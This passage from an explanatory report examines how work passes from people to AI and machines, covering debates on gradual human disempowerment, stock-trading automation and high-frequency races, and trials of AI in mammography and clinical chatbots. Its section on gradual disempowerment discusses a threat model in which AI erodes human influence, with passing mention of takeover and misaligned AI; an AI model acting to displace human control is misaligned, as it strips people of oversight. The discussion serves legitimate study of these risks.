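A handover creates businesses that would lose money if anyone reversed it. Suppliers can spend some of their revenue lobbying for rules or public funding that favour machines, which brings them more revenue. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs, employees and service firms whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued expansion. The people who used to do the work move to other jobs, and their professional associations lose members and money.

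This bloc is a conjecture, and lobbying can also prevent a handover. Doctors, for example, have strong professional bodies that can press for rules requiring human sign-off. These bodies have the most influence while the profession is still large, so they are more likely to succeed if they lobby before a handover shrinks it.

Customers also get used to the faster service that machines provide. At the hypothetical clinic with two radiologists, faster results led local doctors to send twice as many patients. If the radiologists took back all the reading at their old pace, they would need 4,000 hours a year, twice as many as before the handover. With only its old staff, the clinic would have to turn away half its patients or make them wait. A newspaper that went back to slower reporting might lose readers who now expect a story within minutes.

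People can also become attached to the machines. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with household robots within days. Nursing-home residents might likewise object if staff took away a companion device. But human workers can return if customers dislike what a machine provides.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Position*. They first published the argument in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, their term for humans losing influence through many small steps rather than a sudden AI takeover.

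Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed reasonably aligned with human interests only because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence. Kulveit and colleagues then assume that AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. Firms and governments would then hand over more and more work to AI, because those that held back would fall behind.

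With each handover, institutions need people slightly less and have less reason to look after them. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another, so people who have lost economic importance find it harder to win political protection. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and no single handover does much harm. But the loss of influence may be permanent, because people eventually have little left to bargain with.

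The claim that governments look after people because they depend on their work is only partly true. Votes, laws and moral convictions also lead governments to look after pensioners and people who are too ill to work. A defender of the claim could reply that working people won those protections for themselves and their families, and that the protections might weaken once nobody's work matters. Governments of oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison because they depend less on taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can survive at least a partial loss of that dependence.

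The assumption that AI can replace people almost everywhere is also open to doubt, especially for physical care. Laws can reserve some decisions for people, though competition between countries creates pressure to weaken those laws.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that even if machines did all the work, the income would go to their human owners, with AI investing it for them, and governments could tax any income the AI systems earned themselves. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The notes also question why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them. They include a guess that, if AI systems reliably do what people intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration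 of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that such objections shift the burden from one system to another. The state can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, and economic power can shape culture, but all three come to rely less on people at the same time. Ownership, for instance, protects people only while courts and police enforce it.

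Formal authority can also outlast real control. The British government collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. However, people who hold power often notice that they are losing it and resist, as English kings did. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

One claim is that handovers concentrate power among those who own and control the machines, and another is that everyone loses power. The first needs fewer assumptions and is more convincing. Most people would lose their influence either way, so the two outcomes would differ little for them.

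### Slow diffusion and room to correct mistakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have much more time to adapt. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed society. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains their reasoning by describing four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and norms change to support that use. Each step depends on progress in the earlier ones, so the full effects take decades.

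Narayanan says in his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A hospital might therefore try software in one department, find its errors and change course while it still has staff who can do the work.

Rapid gains in AI's abilities since 2025 don't refute this argument, because the argument is that adoption takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't count disappointing models as support for it either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers persuaded by the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis.

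*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow adoption also helps only if someone uses the time. Over ten uneventful years, the hospital that stopped recruiting radiologists lost its ability to go back. Whether people can correct mistakes depends on whether they discover them before the handover becomes too hard to reverse.

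### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, because all their feedback loops make the problem worse. Job losses may also provoke strikes, new laws or revolts that slow or redirect the process. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules protecting its members from AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

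Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and social security to soften the effects of job losses, and China's government to control AI more tightly. Disempowerment is therefore more likely to take several different paths than a single worldwide one.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth change, but resistance doesn't always reverse a handover. The direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order. Two of the mechanisms in the critique, lock-in and a bloc with an interest in AI's expansion, would make a handover harder to reverse. Jedlička also doesn't estimate how likely successful resistance is, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

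### What observations would tell the theories apart

The speed of adoption does little to distinguish gradual disempowerment from normal technology, since both theories predict gradual change. Organisations' responses to handovers that turn out badly are more informative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations should usually find serious errors and restore human work while they still have the staff to do it. It would support the lock-in theories if organisations kept systems they knew to be worse than human workers because nobody was left to do the work.

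Temporary staff shortages could provide a natural experiment. Researchers could compare hospitals that automated during a shortage with similar hospitals that had no shortage. If the two groups still worked differently years after wages had returned to normal, the shortage would have had a lasting effect. The researchers would also need cost data, since the first group may have kept the software simply because it worked well.

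Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest testing for the layoff trap by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. The effect should be strongest in industries with many small competitors. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. A recession could produce the same pattern, so a good test would compare industries that automated at different rates.

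Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because its worst effects would come late. An early sign would be institutions treating people worse as they need human work less, even where people can still vote and sue. If voters kept winning protections while wages shrank as a share of income, the claim about dependence would look much weaker. Large differences between countries that use the same technology would support Jedlička instead.

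*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment on a smaller scale, in people's actual use of chatbots. It treats deference to AI as harmful only when the deference distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own. By that standard, a doctor who accepts most of a program's findings has not necessarily lost any authority.

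## What market records show about trading

Machines have taken over more of stock trading than of the other four activities, and exchanges have kept detailed records of the change. The records show what share of trades went through the trading floor, when each order arrived and what investors paid. They rarely show whether a person or a program made the decision, because people can enter orders electronically and programs can carry out a person's plan.

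### What people did on the trading floor

Traders on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) once made every deal on its floor, where specialists and floor brokers did most of the work. Each specialist, now called a designated market maker, had a duty to keep trading orderly in certain stocks. Floor brokers bought and sold for clients such as investment funds. Their number fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

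A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, a common measure of what trading costs. A market maker who offers to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01 earns two cents on each share it buys and resells, unless the price moves in between. Floor brokers were most useful for large orders. If a fund offered 200,000 shares at once, the price would drop, so its broker sold a few at a time and watched how the others on the floor reacted.

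Specialists and brokers on the floor dealt with each other every day, which discouraged them from taking unfair advantage. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, explain that a specialist could punish a broker who exploited private information by giving that broker worse prices later. They cite a study which found that when the exchange moved stocks to new places on the floor, breaking up such relationships, trading costs rose and took about three months to come back down. But the floor also put outsiders at a disadvantage, because people on it could see an order from elsewhere and decide last whether to trade against it.

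### A contest between people and programs

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM let people and trading programs compete in the same laboratory market for the first time. They used the type of market that most stock exchanges run, in which anyone can post or accept a price at any moment. Each trader had private limits. For example, a buyer for whom a unit was worth $2 gained 20 cents by buying it for $1.80.

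*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Cliff and colleagues, 2011), a review for the British government, describes the experiment in detail. It had six runs, each with equal numbers of people and programs. The programs could have reacted much faster than the people, so the IBM team made them pause between actions, for about one second in five runs and five seconds in the other. In the faster runs, any new offer or trade also ended the pause.

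The programs outperformed people every time. On average, people earned 87.6% of what they would have earned if all trades had taken place at the price where supply equals demand, while the programs earned 102.6%. The programs exceeded 100% because people accepted worse prices than they needed to. De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment a decade later, and programs outperformed people again.

One of the two IBM programs, which Cliff had invented, combined fixed rules with learning. A seller using it started from the lowest price it could accept, say $2, added a profit margin of perhaps 10%, and asked for $2.20. After each market event, simple if-then rules determined whether to raise or lower the margin, and a learning formula determined by how much.

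The programs therefore quoted prices as well as people did, measured by gains from trade. But there were only six runs, and researchers who ran similar experiments warned that results varied a lot between sessions. The laboratory market also had no company news, huge orders or reputations, so it didn't test much of what a floor broker did.

### How the floor shrank

The NYSE began automating long before the IBM experiment. Hendershott and Moulton give the main steps and the floor's share of trading volume at various dates.

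| Date | Step | Floor's share of NYSE volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Electronic delivery of orders for 100 shares | |
| 1990–91 | | 70% |
| 1997 | | 55% |
| 2000 | Automatic execution of some orders, up to 1,099 shares | |
| 2002 | Traders elsewhere can see the list of waiting orders | |
| 2003 | Software updates the best prices, which specialists used to do by hand | |
| June 2006 | | Just over 20% |
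| October 2006 to January 2007 | "Hybrid" market: automatic execution up to a million shares | |
| Mid-2007 | | Under 10% |

In *Automated Liquidity Provision and the Demise of Traditional Market Making*, Gerig and Michayluk (2018) use Hendershott and Moulton's data to put the fall at 52% to 8% between January 1999 and May 2007. The specialists' own share fell from 16% to 2.5%. These figures measure where trades took place, and many of the electronic orders still came from people at desks.

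The exchange gave three reasons for the Hybrid market: some customers wanted faster trades, rising volumes were easier to handle electronically, and a new federal rule protected an exchange's prices only if traders could get them automatically. Under that rule, other markets could ignore a better price on the NYSE if getting it meant waiting for a specialist. This made the move to automated trading more urgent, although regulation often slows such changes.

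Gerig and Michayluk offer a theory of why programs could quote better prices than specialists. A market maker's main danger is trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a stock is equally likely to be worth $99 or $101, and 30% of orders come from people who know which. A specialist who watches only this stock must charge a buyer $100.30 to break even. A program also watches a similar stock, whose value moves the same way 90% of the time. If someone is buying the similar stock, the first stock is more likely to be worth $101, and the paper's formula gives a break-even price of about $100.50. If someone is selling the similar stock, the buyer of the first is probably uninformed, and the break-even price is about $100.06.

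The program therefore undercuts the specialist on the safe trades and leaves the dangerous ones. Those lose the specialist 20 cents each at $100.30, so the specialist has to raise the price to $100.50 and loses most of the business. In practice, specialists also watched related stocks, but they could not follow thousands at once.

Two of the steps in the table were also natural experiments, with different results. In 2003, the exchange introduced automatic price updates for a few stocks at a time. Hendershott reports in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* that programs traded more once they had quicker information, and that spreads narrowed, especially for large companies. "Algorithmic trading" here means that a program decides the timing, price or size of orders.

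The Hybrid market, by contrast, raised trading costs. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that it cut the time to complete an order from ten seconds to less than one but widened spreads. The 2007 draft compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, an exchange without a floor, and found no sign that the increase was temporary. The change helped investors who wanted speed but hurt those who wanted the cheaper trades that the floor had provided.

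### The speed race

Once programs quoted the prices, small differences in speed became valuable. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) recounts that faster connections soon made the cable obsolete.

An invented example shows what such a cable is for:

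1. A fund that tracks the US stock market is worth $100.00 a share. A trading firm in New York offers to buy shares at $99.99 and sell them at $100.01.
2. In Chicago, the price of a contract on the same stocks jumps, so a share of the fund is now worth $100.05. The firm's offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date, or "stale".
3. Ten firms see the jump at the same instant. The one that made the offer sends a message to cancel it, and the other nine send orders to buy at $100.01.
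4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation has a one in ten chance of being first. Otherwise, one of the nine buys for $100.01 what is worth $100.05, and the first firm loses four cents a share.

Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency is the delay before a message arrives). The firm that offers prices usually loses, even though everyone in the example has the same public information and equally good equipment.

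Each price jump costs the quoting firm 3.6 cents on average (nine-tenths of four cents), and investors end up paying for it. The firm could instead make 0.4 cents per jump as a sniper, so to keep quoting it needs to earn at least four cents from ordinary investors between jumps. At one cent per share, that takes four investors who each trade one share. If only two come, the firm has to widen the spread by quoting about 1.7 cents above and below the true value instead of one.

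Until recently, nobody could measure how often this happens, because ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message to and from the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and at least one failed.

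Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the runner-up was five to ten millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that without these races, investors would pay 17% less in spreads. They put the total at stake at about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, but they got that figure by applying London's results to other countries, whose markets may work differently. The total ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together the messages had to be, and how many participants were needed, to count as a race. A private investor would hardly notice the cost, which is about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

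A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in these races, so no one can approve or stop an individual trade during one. People choose the strategy and limits beforehand and watch totals and alarms afterward. They have therefore given up authority over single trades, even at firms where they still write all the rules.

### Why firms cannot slow down alone

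All the firms could save money if they agreed to use slower equipment, since each would win about as often as before. But a firm that slowed down alone would win fewer races and lose more money on stale offers, the same trap the two automating firms faced in the earlier payoff table. Clever traders are also under pressure to be fast. Miles and Cliff (2019) note in *A Cloud-Native Globally Distributed Financial Exchange Simulator* that a quick trader can beat a cleverer one by changing the market before the other has finished calculating.

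In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose changing the exchange's rules instead, so that it collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. In the example, the firm's cancellation would usually arrive before the period ended, so it would count even if nine buy orders had arrived first. If the firm failed to cancel in time, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards $100.05.

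Speed would still matter slightly. A firm that is ten millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news came in the last ten millionths of a second of a period. With periods of a tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 10,000.

Trading in batches would end most of the waste, but it wouldn't bring human traders back, since a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react. An exchange or a regulator would also have to adopt the rule. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms earning billions from races have a strong incentive to keep the present system, and regulators have not agreed on what to do.

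### When New York closed its floor

By early 2020, the NYSE was the only one of 13 registered US stock exchanges that still had human floor traders, and about 80% of its volume was electronic. On 23 March it closed the floor because of COVID-19. Electronic trading continued and market makers worked remotely, but floor brokers could not trade.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure as a natural experiment. Because the pandemic was disrupting every market at the time, simply comparing prices before and after would have been misleading, so they compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq. If spreads had risen from 10 to 16 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 15 cents on Nasdaq, for instance, the method would attribute only one cent of the increase to the closure.

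When the NYSE's trading floor closed, spreads widened relative to Nasdaq and prices became less accurate. Pricing errors grew by 2% to 6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from the University at Buffalo, Roesch's employer. That is a modest effect, since a ten-cent error would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. But the floor handled only about a fifth of the exchange's volume, and closing it made trading worse even for investors who had never used a floor broker.

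The exchange reopened the floor in two steps, which helped the researchers investigate the cause. On 26 May about 80 brokers came back, a quarter of the total according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, while the market makers stayed away. Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reported that some market makers returned on that date but could not yet accept spoken bids and offers. Brogaard and colleagues conclude from the two reopenings that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients get better results by letting a broker use some discretion.

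Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found, however, that the exchange's estimates of closing auction results became much more accurate while the floor was closed. The exchange publishes these estimates before the end of the auction, which sets each stock's final price of the day. Orders already matched five minutes before the end rose from 56% to 84% of the eventual total. The gap between the estimated and final prices shrank by about 31%. All these gains disappeared after the floor reopened.

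The likely reason is that floor brokers could enter and change orders after the deadline for everyone else, and the published estimates left out those orders until five minutes before the close. A program with the same privilege would cause the same problem. Roesch says that the closure made auctions worse. Hu and Murphy disagree, although they looked mainly at the early estimates. Their study doesn't contradict the finding that spreads widened during normal trading.

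Aquilina and colleagues attribute the long fall in trading costs since the 1990s broadly to the move from people to electronic markets. That fall reflects automation as a whole, while the closure removed only the work that people still did in 2020, when programs had long since taken over most of the routine orders. The remaining brokers could therefore be worth keeping even if bringing back the floor of 1990 would make trading slower and more expensive.

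The exchange reversed the closure within about two months because it still had the room, the rules and the brokers, and market makers had kept working from elsewhere. The episode is therefore weak evidence about older handovers, after which most of the people have left. The result has not led other US exchanges to open floors. A floor benefits investors in general through better prices, so an exchange may not earn enough from it to cover the expense.

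The NYSE has a financial reason to keep its brokers. Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on their special closing orders brought the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. The exchange instead defends the floor in *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) by arguing that market makers who run auctions by hand add human judgement when a price is especially hard to set.

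### Corporate bonds

Corporate bond trading is now becoming automated, as stock trading did two decades ago. A large company usually has one main kind of share but may have dozens of bonds with different interest rates and maturity dates, and many of these bonds rarely trade. Programs then have few recent prices to learn from, and a dealer who knows which funds might want a particular bond has an advantage.

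Electronic methods now handle about 35% of block trades (those worth at least $5 million) in US investment-grade bonds, up from 7% just under a decade earlier, according to Barclays figures published by Treasury & Risk in May 2026. Human traders still handle the rest, though the bank's analysts think electronic platforms could eventually take as much as 60%. Across bond trades of all sizes, electronic requests for quotes overtook voice trading for the first time in 2025, with 40% against 37%.

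A fund's trader can send an electronic request for a quote to several dealers at once, and either a person or a program at each dealer can answer. On Tradeweb, one of the main platforms, algorithms account for about 54% of the volume of US high-grade bonds traded this way. Morgan Stanley's program can now handle deals of up to $12 million, and trades above $5 million make up 12% of its volume, up from a couple of percent five years ago.

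Costs have fallen at the same time. The average spread on trades above $5 million fell from about 0.076% to 0.047% in two years, or from $3,800 to $2,350 on a $5 million trade, according to MarketAxess, a platform that earns its money from electronic trading. The studies of the NYSE separated the effect of automation from other causes, but nobody has done so for these trades.

Zornitsa Todorova of Barclays doesn't think the trend is bad for human traders. The largest trades are getting larger, and the deals people still arrange by voice are becoming more complicated. Brokers in the stock market also kept the large and awkward orders, but only a small fraction of those brokers remained.

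### Rules, learning and "AI's share"

Some widely quoted figures seem to show that AI does nearly all trading. *SHIFT* (2020), a paper on a market simulator, repeats a 2013 estimate that algorithms accounted for 85% of market volume. It also cites JPMorgan analysts who attributed only 10% of stock trading in 2017 to investors who pick shares by studying companies. Gerig and Michayluk quote figures showing that high-frequency trading grew from 21% of the US market in 2005 to 61% in 2009.

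None of these figures measures the use of AI. If a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares and a program splits the order into small pieces, the whole sale can count as algorithmic trading, even though a person decided to sell. The 10% figure is based on investors' reasons for trading, so the other 90% can include people who trade for different reasons. High-frequency trading refers to how fast a firm trades, and its programs may follow rules that someone wrote by hand.

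A rule-based program might sell 1,000 shares every minute until the whole order is sold, while a learning system would adjust its pace based on patterns in past data. Many programs combine fixed rules with learning, as the one in the IBM experiment did, and an exchange records only the resulting orders. Market records therefore support the claim that programs handle most stock orders, but they can't show how much of that work involves learning.

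Some funds and private investors now also use agents built on large language models, which can read news and company reports, suggest trades and sometimes place them. These agents are far too slow for trading where millionths of a second decide who gets the trade. They are more likely to compete with analysts, and with brokers whose advantage is understanding information that isn't in the price data.

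Traders have good reasons to doubt an agent that did well in tests. Such tests often replay old market data, a method Miles and Cliff call fundamentally flawed because the agent's own orders can't move the recorded prices. In a replay, an agent can sell a million shares at the recorded price, but in a real market the sale would have sharply lowered that price. A language model may also appear to predict a company's collapse because it read about the collapse during training. Trading with real money avoids both problems, but a few good months may still be luck.

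## What trials show about AI in medical diagnosis

Medical researchers can test AI in randomised trials, whereas trading firms often find out whether a program works by risking money on it. In breast screening, researchers have run such trials with more than 100,000 women.

### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists judge every mammogram. Vara estimates that around 97% of the scans are normal, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

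Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans with a score of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.

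Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Radiologists may look harder at a scan they know is high-risk and raise fewer false alarms about one they know is probably normal.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

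| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
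| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. For every 100,000 women, radiologists did about 115,500 readings with AI and 207,500 without it, a difference of 92,000. Double reading takes more than two readings per woman because radiologists meet to discuss difficult cases. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, AI saves about 1,840 hours, or nearly a year of one radiologist's work. Nobody measured the time saved, and radiologists may work more slowly when they know there is no second reader.

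### How the trial counted missed cancers

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screening rounds after the earlier screening missed them. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out that the new method was much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers given the smaller workload, so the ratio of the new method's rate to the old one's had to be below 1.20.

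The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. Since the whole range is below 1.20, screening with AI passed the test. But the range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women under double reading, so the true effect of AI could be anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000.

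ecancer's press release on the trial, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nonetheless presents the 12% difference as an established reduction. If the true difference is that small, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because every additional cancer found at screening raises it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI probably found some of the additional cancers earlier than a later screening would have. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment.

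Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest-grade ones increased the most, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers mattered, because catching those early would leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

### What the remaining radiologist did

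The trial removed a second reader for most women but did not test the software alone. At least one radiologist read every scan and decided whether to recall the woman. The software gave 3,800 women a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. If the software had recalled every woman it scored 10, more than three times as many women would have returned for tests, most of them unnecessarily.

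Software that recalled only women with a score of 10 would also have missed some cancers. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women in the trial, 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were in women with scores of 1 to 9, whose scans only one radiologist read.

The results for women with the lowest scores show why companies want to remove that radiologist too. About three-quarters of the group, 30,464 women, scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 scans. If the software had cleared these women without a radiologist, it would have eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six more cancers, or 15 per 100,000 women screened. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

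A Swedish study of 55,581 women came closer to testing software alone. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that AI by itself, and AI with one radiologist, performed about as well as two radiologists. The study was not randomised. Two radiologists and the software judged the same scans, and the researchers worked out what each combination would have found. Radiologists discussed the scans the software flagged before recalling any women, so "AI alone" still included human judgement about which of those women to recall.

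### The British trial and autonomous reading

A much larger trial in the United Kingdom, called EDITH, will test AI as the second reader. The government announced that it would involve nearly 700,000 women and have £11 million in funding, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Major AI breast cancer trial set to begin in England*. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres and a planned start of May 2026.

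EDITH has three groups, and the method a centre uses on a given clinic day is chosen at random. The table compares the three groups with MASAI and with the use for which Vara's software is certified in Europe.

| Arrangement | People who read a low-risk scan | People who read a high-risk scan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 | 2 |
| MASAI | 1 | 2 |
| EDITH, AI as second reader | 1 | 1, plus others if the AI and the reader disagree |
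| EDITH, AI sorts the scans | 1 | 2 |
| Vara's autonomous mode | 0 | At least 1 |

The EDITH researchers will count AI as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. They randomly assign each centre one AI product, so the results should depend less on a single company's software than MASAI's do. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, and data on interval cancers will take years longer.

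Vara's certification therefore goes beyond the evidence from trials. The company's main study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women in Germany. The Next Web reported that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised. Radiologists also still read every scan, so the study provides little direct evidence on how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the scans that the software clears. The MASAI figures for low scores are encouraging on this point, but they come from a different company's product.

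Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the autonomous mode immediately. It argues that the certificate gives the people who write screening guidelines a product to consider for the first time and allows more research on autonomous reading in real programmes.

Other specialties allowed autonomous reading earlier. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks the retina for damage caused by diabetes and is used in primary care clinics. ChestLink later received European clearance to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, as *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. Both programs deal with a narrow question and a standard type of image, so their errors are easier to count than those of a program that talks to patients.

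### Chatbots that take medical histories

Diagnosis often begins with questions about symptoms and past illnesses, and language models can now ask them. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They ran the trial at two hospitals in western China, a country where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a general doctor. PreA questioned patients, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and analysed data from 2,069 of them.

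Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the reports on other patients, so they saved about 1.1 minutes per patient, or nearly a quarter of their time. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so the whole process took them longer. Help from staff made no measurable difference.

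Part of the benefit may have come from having any written history. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of such tools, notes that the reports in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire might also have shortened the consultations. The trial's main outcomes were time and people's ratings, so it provides little evidence on whether patients became healthier.

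The doctors seem to have used the time they saved to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. The researchers did not choose the participating doctors at random, so other differences could explain some of this gap.

Google has tested a more ambitious system, AMIE, with real patients at a Boston clinic. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. A hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical records. It was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

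Reviewers who did not know which lists and plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' and its treatment plans as equally safe. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. But the doctors had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so this was not a comparison with doctors working alone. The list may also have influenced the diagnosis entered in the records, which would make AMIE look more accurate. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine the patient.

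The study had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. A doctor watched every chat, ready to interrupt, so it did not save labour. No doctor needed to interrupt, which suggests that later studies could use less supervision, but a sample of 100 chats could easily have missed problems that occur once in several hundred.

A later version of AMIE can hold video consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot study in which actors played patients. An automated evaluation scored AMIE's diagnostic reasoning at 97.5% and primary care doctors' at 76.2%. Actors follow a script with a correct answer, while real patients may forget symptoms or have several illnesses at once.

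### Chatbots that advise clinicians

The strongest trial of a language model that advises clinicians while they work took place in Kenya, where clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, provide much of the primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult, a tool that read each officer's notes during the consultation and offered advice the officer could ignore, at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. They published the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

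The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

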